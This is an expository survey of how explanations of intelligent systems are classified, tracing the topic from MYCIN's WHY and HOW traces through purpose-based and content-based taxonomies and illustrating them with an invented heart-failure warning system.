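# Classifying explanations of intelligent systems by what they do for users

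## Explanations of intelligent systems and the properties used to sort them

An explanation of an intelligent system is material that the system offers to help someone understand, judge or use its output or its workings. It may be a sentence, a chart, a list of rules or a whole conversation. Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, require that the receiver be able to understand the material, and so learn more about the thing explained, and that the material meet the receiver's expectations. Both conditions depend on the receiver, so the same text can explain a warning to a cardiologist but not to the patient. The more recent *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) likewise lists a target group, with its own background knowledge, as a component of an explanation, along with the system, the thing explained and the context.

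Definitions differ on how much of the system an explanation must describe. According to the survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), some require it to describe the inner workings, such as algorithms and decision rules, while others require only reasons for the current result. The broad definition above covers both. It also covers explanations that are inaccurate or help nobody, because accuracy and helpfulness are things to check once an explanation exists.

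Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, count dozens of classifications of explanations across the disciplines. Classifications for computer systems go back to a medical program of the 1970s.

### MYCIN's "how" and "why"

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reaches conclusions from specialists' knowledge, often written as if-then rules. A group at Stanford built it to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*, rated 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certainty. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules whose conclusions concerned identity. Each condition in those rules could then become a new goal, which MYCIN pursued through further rules or by asking the physician.

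The physician could reply to MYCIN's question with another question. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program displays the rule behind its question. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one step up the reasoning and shows that MYCIN is trying to determine the family in order to identify the organism. HOW moves down the reasoning, to the basis for what MYCIN has already established. When the physician asks about the organism's relation to oxygen, MYCIN cites a rule and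 a degree of certainty, and for the gram stain it cites the physician's own answer to question 11.

MYCIN needed little extra machinery to answer WHY and HOW. As it ran, it recorded a tree in which each node held a goal, the rules tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. It answered WHY by reading up the tree and HOW by reading down it, and it produced the English from templates for the 60 or so building blocks that made up its rules. WHY therefore had a single meaning, which Clancey spells out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*: which rule contains this goal, and what does that rule draw a conclusion about? A physician who typed WHY to find out why the rule was medically sound was still shown that rule.

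Scott and colleagues also listed nine kinds of explanation that such a program should be able to give, including how it made a decision, why it did not use a piece of information, and what it is currently doing. This list already roughly classifies explanations by the question each one answers.

### Properties, options, types and taxonomies

An invented case makes the vocabulary easier to follow. A hospital runs a system that reads patients' measurements and warns the staff when someone may be developing heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot supply the body with enough blood. The system issues a warning about one patient, and it could attach any of four explanations:

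- A: the three measurements that most raised the patient's score, namely rapid weight gain, fast breathing and low blood oxygen.
- B: the medical reason those measurements matter, which is that a weakly pumping heart lets fluid collect in the lungs and limbs, adding weight and making breathing harder.
- C: the reading that would have removed the warning. Had blood oxygen stood at 95 per cent instead of 90, the system would have issued none.
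- D: the share of past warnings that proved right, here 60 of the last 100.

The hospital, the system and the numbers are all fictional.

A property is one respect in which explanations can differ, and an option is one of the values a property can take. Audience is a property, for example, and "novice" is one of its options. A type is a named class of explanations that share certain options. One type is the counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. A taxonomy is a set of properties or types, with rules for placing each explanation.

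Some taxonomies arrange types of explanation in a tree. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, first separates explanations of events in the world from explanations of how a system reasoned. Southwick then divides the explanations of reasoning into three types, according to whether they describe the steps taken, the overall strategy or the underlying causes in the domain. Each explanation has one named type, and a designer can take in the whole scheme at a glance. However, because the splits come in a fixed order, each further distinction means dividing every branch again. A designer who also cares whether an explanation reaches the nurse as text or as a chart would have to split every type in two.

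A list of independent properties avoids this repetition. Lacave and Díez's list for Bayesian networks, which reason with probabilities over a graph of linked variables, has ten properties in three groups: content, communication, and adaptation to the user. The property "display of explanations", for instance, has the options text, graphics and multimedia. The ten properties have 27 options in total. If each explanation takes one option per property, there are (3 × 2 × 2 × 2) × (3 × 3 × 3) × (3 × 3 × 3) = 17,496 possible combinations, and a tree would need an end point for each.

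Most of those combinations have no name, and many will never occur. The properties are also less independent in practice than in theory, since a causal explanation of a network makes sense only if its links represent causes. No single list suits every system, either. Lacave and Díez (2004) drop the property that concerns the wording of probabilities and keep the other nine in their companion review, *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*. A list lets a designer describe almost any explanation precisely but doesn't help them decide which combinations are worth building, so named types remain useful for that decision.

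Some schemes fall in between. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) classifies answers by the level of the knowledge behind them (the particular case, the domain, or theory about the domain) and by which of four kinds of knowledge it is. This gives a grid of twelve cells, some of which hold more than one type of answer.

### Algorithm, logical structure and use

Engineers often classify explanations by the algorithm that produces them. A method is post-hoc if it runs after the model has produced its output, model-agnostic if it needs no access to the model's internals, and local if it explains a single output. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses all three labels to define its subject. Developers can use these labels to determine which methods will run on a given model.

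The developer learns much less about the reader from these properties. A developer could produce both A and C by changing the patient's readings and watching the score, which would make both post-hoc, model-agnostic and local. But a nurse needs A to learn what drove the warning and C to learn how close the patient is to the threshold. The 2025 taxonomy adds audience as a subcategory, with options that include the system's creator and the person subject to its decision. Its stated reason is that the scheme it adapts represents audience poorly.

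Explanations can be sorted by logical structure, an approach drawn from philosophy of science. Mueller and colleagues list four conceptions of explanation. The first three treat it as deduction, as an account of causal mechanisms, and as statistical inference. On the fourth, pragmatic view, whether an explanation is good depends on who is asking and in what situation. By this scheme, B is causal, D is statistical, and a chain of MYCIN rules is close to deduction with degrees of certainty attached. Under at least the first three conceptions, anyone can sort an explanation by inspecting it, without knowing about the algorithm or the reader.

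But a single set of logical relations can support explanations that serve quite different purposes. Southwick gives an example that amounts to a knowledge base containing P, "if P then R" and "if R then S". Someone who observes S and wants to know what caused it should be given P, while someone who wants to know how the program reached S should be given the whole chain. A diagnostic program gets both kinds of request. Heart failure may explain a patient's breathlessness, but the physician may also want to know how the program inferred heart failure from breathlessness.

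To sort explanations by use, one starts with a person's need and identifies what each explanation enables that person to do. *MetaExplainer* (2025) follows this order. It first uses the Explanation Ontology, a formal vocabulary that represents fifteen user-centred types of explanation, to find the type that best addresses a user's question. It then looks for algorithms that can produce that type and a template to put the result into words.

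A user's question may not reveal the need behind it. Gilbert thought it unhelpful to classify explanations by the user's question, which is often ambiguous, and preferred to classify the answers by the knowledge a system would derive them from. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's builders, also describes simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, the state of the case and the earlier conversation. This ambiguity is a strong objection to sorting explanations by the wording of questions, but a weaker one to sorting them by use, provided that whoever does the sorting also considers the user and the situation.

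### Why researchers turned from builders to users

Researchers began sorting explanations by use largely because they were disappointed with trace explanations, which recount the steps a system took to reach its output. MYCIN's answers to HOW and WHY were traces, and they began as a programmer's tool. According to the MYCIN group's chapter, Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. The group noticed that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then changed RULE to WHY and added the tree and the HOW command. These changes improved the wording and navigation, but physicians still saw the builders' rules.

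Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, describes an unhelpful explanation from a real program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in too large a dose. To explain how it had checked one patient's thyroid function, the program reported that it had added a thyroid disorder to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the disorder to a third list. The three list operations were record-keeping, which Swartout judged "more likely to confuse than enlighten a physician user". A physician would most want to know that the program was going to reduce the dose, but the only hint of this was the figure 0.67.

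In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run this program and ask aloud any questions that occurred to them. Some asked about method, such as how the program calculated a target level, and its existing explanations could answer those questions. Users also asked for reasons. When one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the drug, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Other questions were about the program's terms, for instance whether "stable" kidney function includes function that is abnormal but unchanging. The trials show that users asked questions the program's traces could not answer, but Swartout did no formal analysis, so it is unknown how common each kind of question was.

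The programmers had known the missing reasons but had not written them into the program. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Clancey found the same problem when he reused MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students, and was surprised by how little the explanations could do for a student.

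Gilbert gives a plausible reason why traces suited builders. A trace shows rules with the details of one case filled in, so the reader has to work out the general rule to learn from it. Someone who already knows the rule base can do this, but the typical user doesn't know it. Gilbert adds that early traces were organised like the knowledge base, were repetitive, gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview, and ignored what the user already knew. Southwick objected that a novice received the same answer as the system's designer. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, found existing explanations far better suited to the engineers maintaining a system than to its end-users.

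Swartout's later system, XPLAIN, supplied the missing reasons by stating the medical grounds for its steps. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, called its explanations excellent but still thought the information best suited to the engineer. These are researchers' judgements, argued mostly from examples, and I would not read them as measurements of how much worse users fared. Later work shows the same pattern. Mueller and colleagues found that much of the work on visualising deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, was aimed at other researchers.

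To account for users, a classification must record more about an explanation than the algorithm or logic behind it, mainly its purpose, content, audience and form. Purpose is what the explanation is intended to do for its user, such as helping a nurse decide whether to call a doctor. Content is the information it conveys, which might be the system's steps, the reasons behind a rule, the overall strategy or, as in D, a record of past performance. Audience is the people it is for, described by their role and knowledge. Form is how the system presents the explanation, what triggers it and how the user can interact with it. For example, the system could show the nurse A as a sentence or a bar chart, with every warning or only on request.

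## What the explanation is meant to do for the user

Purpose is the first of these properties to settle, because it limits what an explanation should contain. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor and a technician looking for a faulty sensor may both ask about the same warning, but they need different facts. Researchers have proposed several lists of purposes since the 1980s. They overlap only partly, mainly because some start from a person trying to understand an event and others from an organisation that wants people to use its system.

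### Leake's eight purposes

After a burglary, the victim mainly needs to know that an open window attracted the burglar. A complete account of the burglar's motives would do nothing to secure the house, though a social worker trying to reform the burglar would need one. With examples like this, Leake, in *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations*, argued that nobody can judge an explanation without knowing the task behind it. Leake listed eight purposes that people have when they explain surprising events, along with the information each one requires:

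- Predicting the event next time requires causes that make it likely and that the person can learn about early enough. At least one cause must be unusual, or the person would have to expect the event all the time.
- Controlling whether the event recurs requires a cause the person can block, and enough warning to know when to block it. A cook who has burnt a cake cannot simply bake everything at a lower temperature.
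- Assigning blame requires knowing who could have prevented the event or voluntarily contributed to it, and whether the outcome or the act was undesirable.
- Repairing a bad situation requires a cause that someone can fix and that no earlier fault will bring back. A new transformer in a television will burn out too if the short circuit remains.
- Choosing a response requires facts that separate the available plans. An insurer may only need to know whether a death was suicide.
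- Learning a new plan requires an account of what a surprising action achieved, such as a driver's odd route that avoids heavy traffic.
- Changing other people's view of an outcome requires causes that excuse someone, or that link the outcome to something good or bad.
- Testing a theory requires an explanation that uses the theory's own rules.

Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, expanded the list to nine purposes without claiming that it was complete. The new list adds two purposes about the person's own beliefs: confirming that the surprising news is reasonable, and finding the mistaken belief that made it surprising. It no longer lists changing other people's views separately. A manager's wish to deflect blame for layoffs now falls under finding out who contributed to them.

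Leake built these requirements into a program called ACCEPTER, which read short stories about surprising events and judged explanations of them. A person entered the purpose of the explanation, and the program tested the causes in it for the qualities that purpose required, such as being unusual or being something a person could block.

One story concerned the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded soon after its launch in 1986. The explanation was that the launch ignited the booster rockets after cold weather had made their seals brittle. When the purpose was to predict future explosions, the launch failed ACCEPTER's test because every shuttle flight begins with one, so it doesn't help predict which flights will explode. The cold passed because it was unusual. When the purpose was to prevent another explosion, the launch counted. ACCEPTER traced four causal links from the launch to the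 explosion and found that an astronaut could block the launch by refusing to fly. It still had to check whether the astronaut could foresee the danger in time.

The program could also reject an entire explanation for one use and accept it for another. When the racehorse Swale died unexpectedly at the height of its career, one explanation was that the exertion of racing had combined with a heart defect. ACCEPTER rejected this explanation for predicting similar deaths from what people ordinarily notice, because a heart defect is not visible. It accepted the explanation for an owner willing to have horses tested, because an electrocardiogram can detect the defect.

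ACCEPTER handled about 20 stories and 30 explanations, enough to show that a designer can spell out a purpose as a set of checks. This makes Leake's list unusually precise. The checks came from Leake's analysis of examples, so the program's results are not evidence about how people choose explanations. The list also concerns events in the world, while the user of an intelligent system often wants to know about the system as well. In the hospital, a doctor looking for something to repair needs a cause in the patient, such as fluid in the lungs, while a technician with the same purpose needs a cause in the software or the sensors.

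### Five goals for questions about a system

Sørmo and colleagues drew up a shorter list for case-based reasoning, in which a system solves a new problem by reusing solutions to similar past ones. The list has five goals, all things a user may want from the system itself. An explanation serves transparency by showing how the system reached its answer, justification by showing why the answer is a good one, and relevance by showing why a question the system asks matters. It serves conceptualisation by clarifying what the system's terms mean, and learning by helping the user understand more about the domain.

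Users of Swartout's digitalis program wanted transparency when they asked about its method, justification when they asked for reasons, and conceptualisation when they asked about its terms. MYCIN's WHY command served the goal of relevance. Transparency and justification should be listed separately because a complete trace of a program's steps may give no reason to believe its conclusion, and a sound medical argument for the conclusion may have little to do with those steps.

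However, most of the five goals come close to describing what an explanation contains. Someone who asks for a justification wants reasons, but a nurse may want them to decide whether to act, and a student to pass an examination. The same reasons might suit both, or the nurse might need a much shorter version. A designer who knows only that the goal is justification still has to find out what the user will do with it.

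### Nine purposes for systems that give advice

Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, list nine purposes of explanation for systems that advise people, from expert systems to the recommender systems that suggest films or products. They combined the seven benefits that Tintarev and Masthoff describe in *Explaining Recommendations* with the five reasons that MYCIN's builders gave in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Only education and debugging were new, because persuasion was already among the seven, and Nunes and Jannach treated understanding as transparency and acceptance as trust. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

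| Purpose | What the explanation should do | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | List the measurements behind a warning |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Give the nurse grounds to act on a correct warning or dismiss a mistaken one |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | Show how many past warnings proved right |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy something | Stress the danger of ignoring the warning |
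| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Replace a column of figures with a plain sentence |
| Education | Let users learn something from the system | Describe how a weak heart lets fluid collect in the lungs |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | Show the recorded weight next to a button for correcting it |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Put the most important measurement first |
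| Debugging | Let users find defects in the system | Show every sensor reading, so that a dead sensor stands out |

Leake's purposes do not correspond neatly to the nine goals. A doctor could use an effective explanation to predict a patient's decline, to prevent it or to choose a treatment, and Leake would treat these as three purposes with different requirements. Efficiency and satisfaction are not on Leake's list because they concern how easily people use an explanation, not which causes it contains. The nine goals are therefore better for describing what a designer hopes to achieve, and Leake's list for choosing which facts to include.

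### From the provider's goal to the explanation

Some of these purposes are means to others, which a flat list doesn't show. Nunes and Jannach found researchers who offered transparency in the hope of gaining users' trust. MYCIN's builders similarly thought that people who understand how a system reached sensible conclusions on several test cases are more likely to trust it on new ones. They also considered understanding a necessary step in educating users, and expected that users who feel they have learnt something would be likely to come back. Transparency is therefore a means to trust, education and continued use, though people would rarely want education for the sake of transparency.

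Nunes and Jannach arrange such connections in three levels. At the top are the goals of stakeholders, typically the system's provider, who want users to accept the system's suggestions, keep using it, learn about the domain or make better decisions. Next are the qualities that users perceive in the system: confidence in their decisions, ease of use, enjoyment, usefulness, trust, scrutability and perceived transparency. At the bottom are the purposes of the explanation itself, where only four of the nine remain: transparency, effectiveness, efficiency and persuasiveness.

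In their worked example, a provider wants long-term relations with its customers. They classify this goal as quality improvement, which they define as improving the correctness of users' decisions by detecting possible flaws in the system. To reach it, the provider needs users to feel confident that the system helps them decide well. To build that confidence, it needs effective explanations, which help users assess whether a suggestion suits them.

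The same chain applies in the hospital. The managers want nurses to make fewer mistakes about which patients need a doctor. Nurses must therefore have confidence in the decisions they make with the system's help, so each explanation should help them assess whether a warning is right for the patient. A designer could then choose explanation A, which lists the three measurements that most raised the score, and add the time of each reading so that nurses can spot outdated ones. If the managers only wanted nurses to obey more warnings, nurses might need to trust the system, explanations might need to be persuasive, and the designer might choose a dramatic account of what happens to untreated patients.

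Leake's account has a similar chain, but it starts from the user. When someone's device stops working, their goal is to use it again, their plan is to repair it, and the purpose of the explanation is to find something to repair. Nunes and Jannach's example starts from the provider, so a designer who follows it could satisfy every level without asking what the user is trying to do.

The levels add one distinction that the flat list lacks, between transparency, which is a purpose of the explanation, and perceived transparency, which is an impression that users form. An explanation can create this impression without describing how the system works, and users' confidence and trust can be just as unfounded. Measurement is needed to tell whether a purpose at the bottom level brings about the quality above it.

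### Two attempts to derive purposes from a principle

All of these lists are based on examples or earlier lists, so they may be incomplete. Two philosophical papers start instead from the idea that explanations matter because of what people can do with them.

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that accuracy and intelligibility, their general term for what people can know or infer about a system, are valuable only in so far as they help people reach their goals. Someone who can reach every goal with an accurate but opaque system has no clear reason to ask for more. Zhou and Danks are responding to an argument that explanations are a luxury. According to that argument, the models people can understand are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the accuracy of the best model overall, and will usually be less accurate.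 They object that this treats accuracy as the only thing people want.

Zhou and Danks then work out what people need to know from what those people can control, using face recognition as an example. Someone the system has identified controls at most the inputs, such as their appearance, and needs to know which inputs made a difference. Someone who uses the system must decide when to rely on it, so they need to know what its output means and under which conditions it works well. Someone who wants to improve the system must change its inner workings, so they need to understand its internal processes. Zhou and Danks call these three kinds of intelligibility difference-making, function-based and causal-process.

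Difference-making information does not specify how a system computes its output. A person can know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing whether it squares each number first or multiplies (x + y) by (x − y). Such information also describes the system, not the world. Explanation C gives the nurse the oxygen reading at which the system would not have issued the warning, but a higher reading would not cure the patient's heart.

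Zhou and Danks accept that if intelligibility is valuable only for reaching goals, a false statement can sometimes improve it. A slightly wrong description of a face recognition system does no harm if its errors concern conditions the user never meets, and a simplification may be easier to use than the full truth. Their principle has more difficulty with a moral requirement they mention themselves, that people affected by a decision be given reasons for it. Someone refused a loan may deserve reasons even if they can't act on them. Zhou and Danks could reply that fair treatment is one of the applicant's goals, but then almost any demand for an explanation would count as serving a goal, and the principle would exclude very little.

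Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by the intervention they target, meaning the point at which someone could change the system or its use. The idea comes from a philosophical account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if manipulating X changes the value of Y or the probabilities of its values. Yao places explanations on two axes, one running from the mechanism of a model to its social setting and the other from a particular case to general behaviour. The combinations give four types:

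| | Mechanism | Social setting |
|---|---|---|
| Particular case | Diagnostic: what in the trained model led to this output | Explication: what would make this output understandable to a person |
| General behaviour | Expectation: how the model tends to behave, given its design | Role: whether the model suits the job people give it |

Yao gives the analogy of someone who has received the wrong prescription. Learning that a trained doctor wrote it is a role explanation, which addresses whether the person was entitled to prescribe. The patient would still need a diagnostic explanation to find out whether the doctor misjudged the case or a diagnostic instrument failed. A single purpose may also require several types of explanation. According to Yao, to hold people accountable for a model's errors, investigators need a diagnostic explanation of the error and a role explanation of the setting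 in which the model operated.

The types overlap, since a diagnostic explanation in clear language would also be an explication. Yao acknowledges such dependencies, noting that an understandable explanation still has to match what the model did. Yao also uses the word "explanation" loosely for the role type, whose examples include regulations and human review of decisions. These may be good ways to manage a system, but they are not something the system gives its users.

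The two schemes sort the four hospital explanations differently. Zhou and Danks would class both A and C as difference-making, because each concerns how inputs affect the output. Yao puts methods that measure the influence of inputs under diagnostic explanations and a tool for exploring "what if" questions under explication, which would separate A from C. Explanation B, the medical reason why the measurements matter, fits neither scheme well, because it is mainly about hearts and lungs, not the system. Yet users of Swartout's program asked for reasons of this sort, which its traces could not supply. Starting from a principle has made the reasoning behind each type clearer but has not produced a complete or agreed list of types.

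### Whose purpose it is

Persuasion is the purpose most likely to be the provider's rather than the user's. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, 2019) gives the example of an online seller who wants customers to buy particular products. Leake gives a more extreme example from the film *Breaking Away*, in which a used-car salesman stalls a car during a test drive and cannot restart it. He tells the buyer that the car runs badly on expensive petrol and must have been filled with it by mistake. He knows this is false, but it is a good explanation for his purpose because it hides a fault and makes the car sound cheap to run.

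Persuasion can also serve the user. MYCIN's builders pointed out that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice, so they must understand the reasons for it and sometimes need persuading that it is appropriate. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as a goal only when it follows from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. By that standard, an explanation that revealed a serious weakness might rightly persuade someone not to use the system.

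A persuasive explanation gets the user to accept a suggestion, while an effective one helps the user decide well. One explanation can do both if the suggestion is good, but not if it is bad. This conflict is one reason why *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) requires any evaluation to state which aim it is investigating. Trust raises the same problem, since a provider can profit from trust that its system does not deserve. If an explanation's purpose is what it should do for the user, persuasion counts as a purpose only when the user has reason to welcome it. Otherwise, a taxonomy should record persuasion as the provider's goal.

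Scrutability, by contrast, gives the user some power over the system, and researchers have paid it little attention. Nunes and Jannach reviewed over 200 papers and found only seven that focused on it, according to Jannach and colleagues.

### One purpose or several

A single explanation can have several purposes. Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 13.4*, give four reasons for a system to tell users why it has asked them a question. The explanation can increase the user's confidence, help an engineer choose better questions, expose a deeper problem when the question turns out to be irrelevant, and teach the user something. In the table's terms, it can serve trust, debugging and education at once. But an explanation that suits one purpose does not necessarily suit another. Leake gives an example in which people explain the same layoffs for nine purposes, and each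 sample explanation is sufficient only for its own purpose.

Nunes and Jannach looked for the purposes of explanations in 190 studies that proposed a technique for generating them or described a tool that provided them. Most studies did not state a purpose explicitly, so the reviewers searched the text for sentences that indicated one. They found a single purpose in 124 studies (65 per cent), none in 21 (11 per cent), and between two and five in the other 45 (24 per cent). Transparency was the most common purpose, followed by effectiveness.

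These figures cover only the aims researchers stated, so they probably understate how many uses the explanations had. A study that mentions only transparency may describe an explanation that also helps an engineer find faults, as MYCIN's displayed rules did. A taxonomy should therefore let an explanation have several purposes, though this makes the purpose property much harder to use. With nine purposes and at least one per explanation, there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible combinations, before considering content, audience or form. A designer can keep this manageable by naming one main purpose, choosing content to suit it, and then checking whether the explanation also serves the other purposes.

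## What the explanation says

After choosing an explanation's purpose, a designer still has to choose its content. The earliest schemes for classifying content came from work on expert systems and focused on how the system reasoned. Later schemes added other information, such as the user's preferences, the options the system rejected and missing facts.

### Steps, strategy and causes

Southwick illustrates three types of content with a program that diagnoses car faults. The program has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die, and it could explain this in three ways:

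- A trace explanation gives the reasoning steps. The user reported that the engine spluttered, and the program has a rule that a spluttering engine may have a faulty filter.
- A strategic explanation gives the overall plan. There are three engine subsystems to check, and the program began with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there.
- A deep explanation gives the underlying cause. A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

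Deep explanations are a kind of justification, because they draw on knowledge of the domain to show why a conclusion is right.

A program can produce a trace from its rules and a record of which ones it used. A strategic explanation also requires an explicit description of the program's plan, and a deep explanation requires a causal model of the domain. Early programs usually had neither. Swartout found that programmers left out the reasons for the rules, and they expressed the plan only through the order in which they wrote them. Commercial expert-system shells, which customers filled with their own rules, rarely went beyond traces, partly because they had to work in any domain.

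Clancey separated these kinds of knowledge using a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under seven. A trace can only repeat the rule. The strategy behind it is to consider side effects before prescribing, and the rule's justification is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. A physician who knows this can weigh stained teeth against the danger of the infection, but the rule alone gives no basis for doing so.

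NEOMYCIN, Clancey's rebuilt version of MYCIN for teaching, stored its strategy as tasks and methods for carrying them out. If a user asks why it matters whether a patient, Mary, has been in hospital recently, NEOMYCIN replies that it is trying to complete the diagnostic information by looking into her medical history, whereas MYCIN would have displayed a rule. Southwick built a simpler strategic explanation into a program about welfare benefits. Before asking whether John has a job and is available for work, the program tells the user that it is trying to show that he is unemployed. Without such announcements, users often face a series of questions that seem unrelated.

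Swartout obtained justifications for XPLAIN by having a computer write the advice program. The computer started from a description of the domain's facts and causes, plus general principles for using them, and recorded which of these led to each part of the code. XPLAIN could then look up the reason for a step. This approach takes more work at the start because someone has to write down the medical knowledge separately from the procedure that uses it.

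Whether an explanation counts as deep depends on what the program already contains. In Southwick's abstract example, a program uses the rule "if P then R". A deep explanation of that rule is that P leads to an intermediate state, P′, which leads to R. If the programmer had given the program those two smaller rules to reason with, the same explanation would be a trace. The program would then need still deeper knowledge to explain why P leads to P′. A designer therefore has to decide how deep an explanation should go, based partly on its purpose. The driver of the car may need to know only that the filter blocks the petrol, while an engineer redesigning the filter needs to know what clogs it.

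### Content in systems that reason with probabilities

Four of the ten properties in Lacave and Díez's scheme describe the content of explanations for Bayesian networks. The most important is focus, meaning the thing explained, which can be the model, the reasoning or the evidence.

An explanation of the model shows the knowledge stored in the network, for example that smoking makes bronchitis more likely. Developers have used such explanations to find mistakes in HEPAR-II, a medical network, and novices can use them to learn about the domain. An explanation of the reasoning concerns a particular case. It may cover how the system reached its result, why it did not reach a result the user expected, or what result different data would have produced.

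An explanation of the evidence accounts for the observed facts with likely values for the unobserved ones, such as a disease that would produce the patient's symptoms. It is often the diagnosis itself. It is not one of Southwick's three types, because it explains the patient rather than the program.

*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) shows how much the method can affect an explanation of evidence. Its example is a small network about a patient who is short of breath. The seven other variables include smoking, bronchitis, tuberculosis, lung cancer, a recent visit to Asia and an X-ray result. One method looks for the most probable combination of values for all seven. In that combination the patient smokes and has bronchitis, but the explanation also has to include the visit to Asia and the X-ray result, which seem irrelevant.

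Another method looks for the most relevant explanation and may leave variables out. It scores each candidate explanation x of the evidence e by the generalised Bayes factor:

P(e given x) / P(e given not x)

Bronchitis alone scores 6.14, so shortness of breath is about six times as probable in a patient with bronchitis as in one without it. The next candidate explanation, that the patient smokes and has tuberculosis or cancer, scores only 1.98. This method therefore gives bronchitis as the whole explanation and leaves out smoking, although the patient probably smokes. A physician choosing a treatment might prefer the short answer, but one who wants to prevent further illness would also need to know about the smoking.

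Lacave and Díez call their second content property "purpose", which can be either description or comprehension. A description displays stored knowledge, intermediate results or further details of a conclusion. In the hospital, a table of probabilities after each reading would be a description. An explanation aimed at comprehension shows how the findings affect the conclusion, separately or together. An example would be the statement that weight gain and low oxygen together raise the risk far more than either does alone. The label "purpose" is misleading because the property does not record what the user wants to do with the information.

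The third property is level. A micro-level explanation covers one variable and the neighbours that changed its probability, while a macro-level explanation follows the main paths from the evidence to the conclusion. In an expert system, the micro level would correspond to a single rule and the macro level to one or more chains of rules.

The last property is whether the explanation is causal. A link from A to B in a Bayesian network is causal only if some mechanism lets the value of A influence the value of B. Otherwise the link shows only that A and B tend to occur together. In heart failure, rapid weight gain and breathlessness often occur together because retained fluid causes both, so a patient who dieted would still have the fluid and the breathlessness. People who want to act on an explanation therefore need to know which links are causal. For estimating risk, a network without causal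 links may be good enough.

Derks and de Waal add a fourth focus, the decision. An explanation of a decision addresses whether the user has enough information to act and, if not, what else to find out. One way to produce it is to calculate the same-decision probability, the probability that the decision would stay the same if the missing information were known.

Suppose the hospital calls a doctor whenever the probability of heart failure is at least 50 per cent, and the system currently estimates it at 60 per cent. The result of a blood test is pending, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If a positive result would raise the probability to 90 per cent and a negative one would lower it to 30 per cent, there is a 50 per cent chance that the test will reverse the decision to call. If the results would instead move the probability to 65 or 55 per cent, the hospital would call the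 doctor either way. The nurse sees the same 60 per cent in both situations, but has a good reason to wait for the test only in the first, assuming that the patient can safely wait.

### What things are, how they work and how to use them

Users also have questions that have little to do with the system's reasoning in a particular case. Haynes, Cohen and Ritter (2009), in *Designs for explaining intelligent agents*, give reusable designs for ontological, mechanistic and operational explanations. They based these designs partly on a study of the questions people asked while working with an intelligent system. In the ordinary sense of these words, ontological content covers what something is, mechanistic content how it works, and operational content how to use it. The hospital's system might explain that its score estimates the risk of heart failure over the next day, that it calculates the score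 from six measurements, and that a nurse can silence a warning by entering a reason.

Researchers can easily overlook operational content when they think of explanation as an account of reasoning. Nunes and Jannach, for example, excluded instructions for using an interface from their review. Definitions have had more attention. In *Explanations of Information Systems*, Haynes (2000) reproduces a list of content types from research on knowledge-based systems that includes terminological content, traces, justifications and strategy. Swartout's users needed terminological content when they asked what "stable" kidney function meant.

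Haynes argues that users may also need to know why a system was designed the way it was. Such an explanation could cite a law or standard the designers had to follow, the alternatives they rejected, or what they intended a feature to do. A program sold in Europe may have a feature because a European ergonomics standard requires it. The hospital's managers might have set a low threshold for warnings because they thought a missed case was worse than a false alarm. Knowing this would help a nurse understand why so many warnings are wrong, but it wouldn't be in a trace of the calculation or a medical textbook.

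### Why, why not, how and what if

A designer can also sort content by the question it answers. For a warning about one patient, the common questions are:

- Why did the system issue this warning?
- Why did it not issue one for the patient in the next bed?
- How did it arrive at the score?
- What would it do if the patient's oxygen level were higher?

Such questions can be ambiguous, as Gilbert objected. Haynes takes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which someone asks why a light is on. The answer could be that somebody flipped the switch or that the household is expecting company. The right answer depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. A why-not question states that alternative, so a designer has less to guess.

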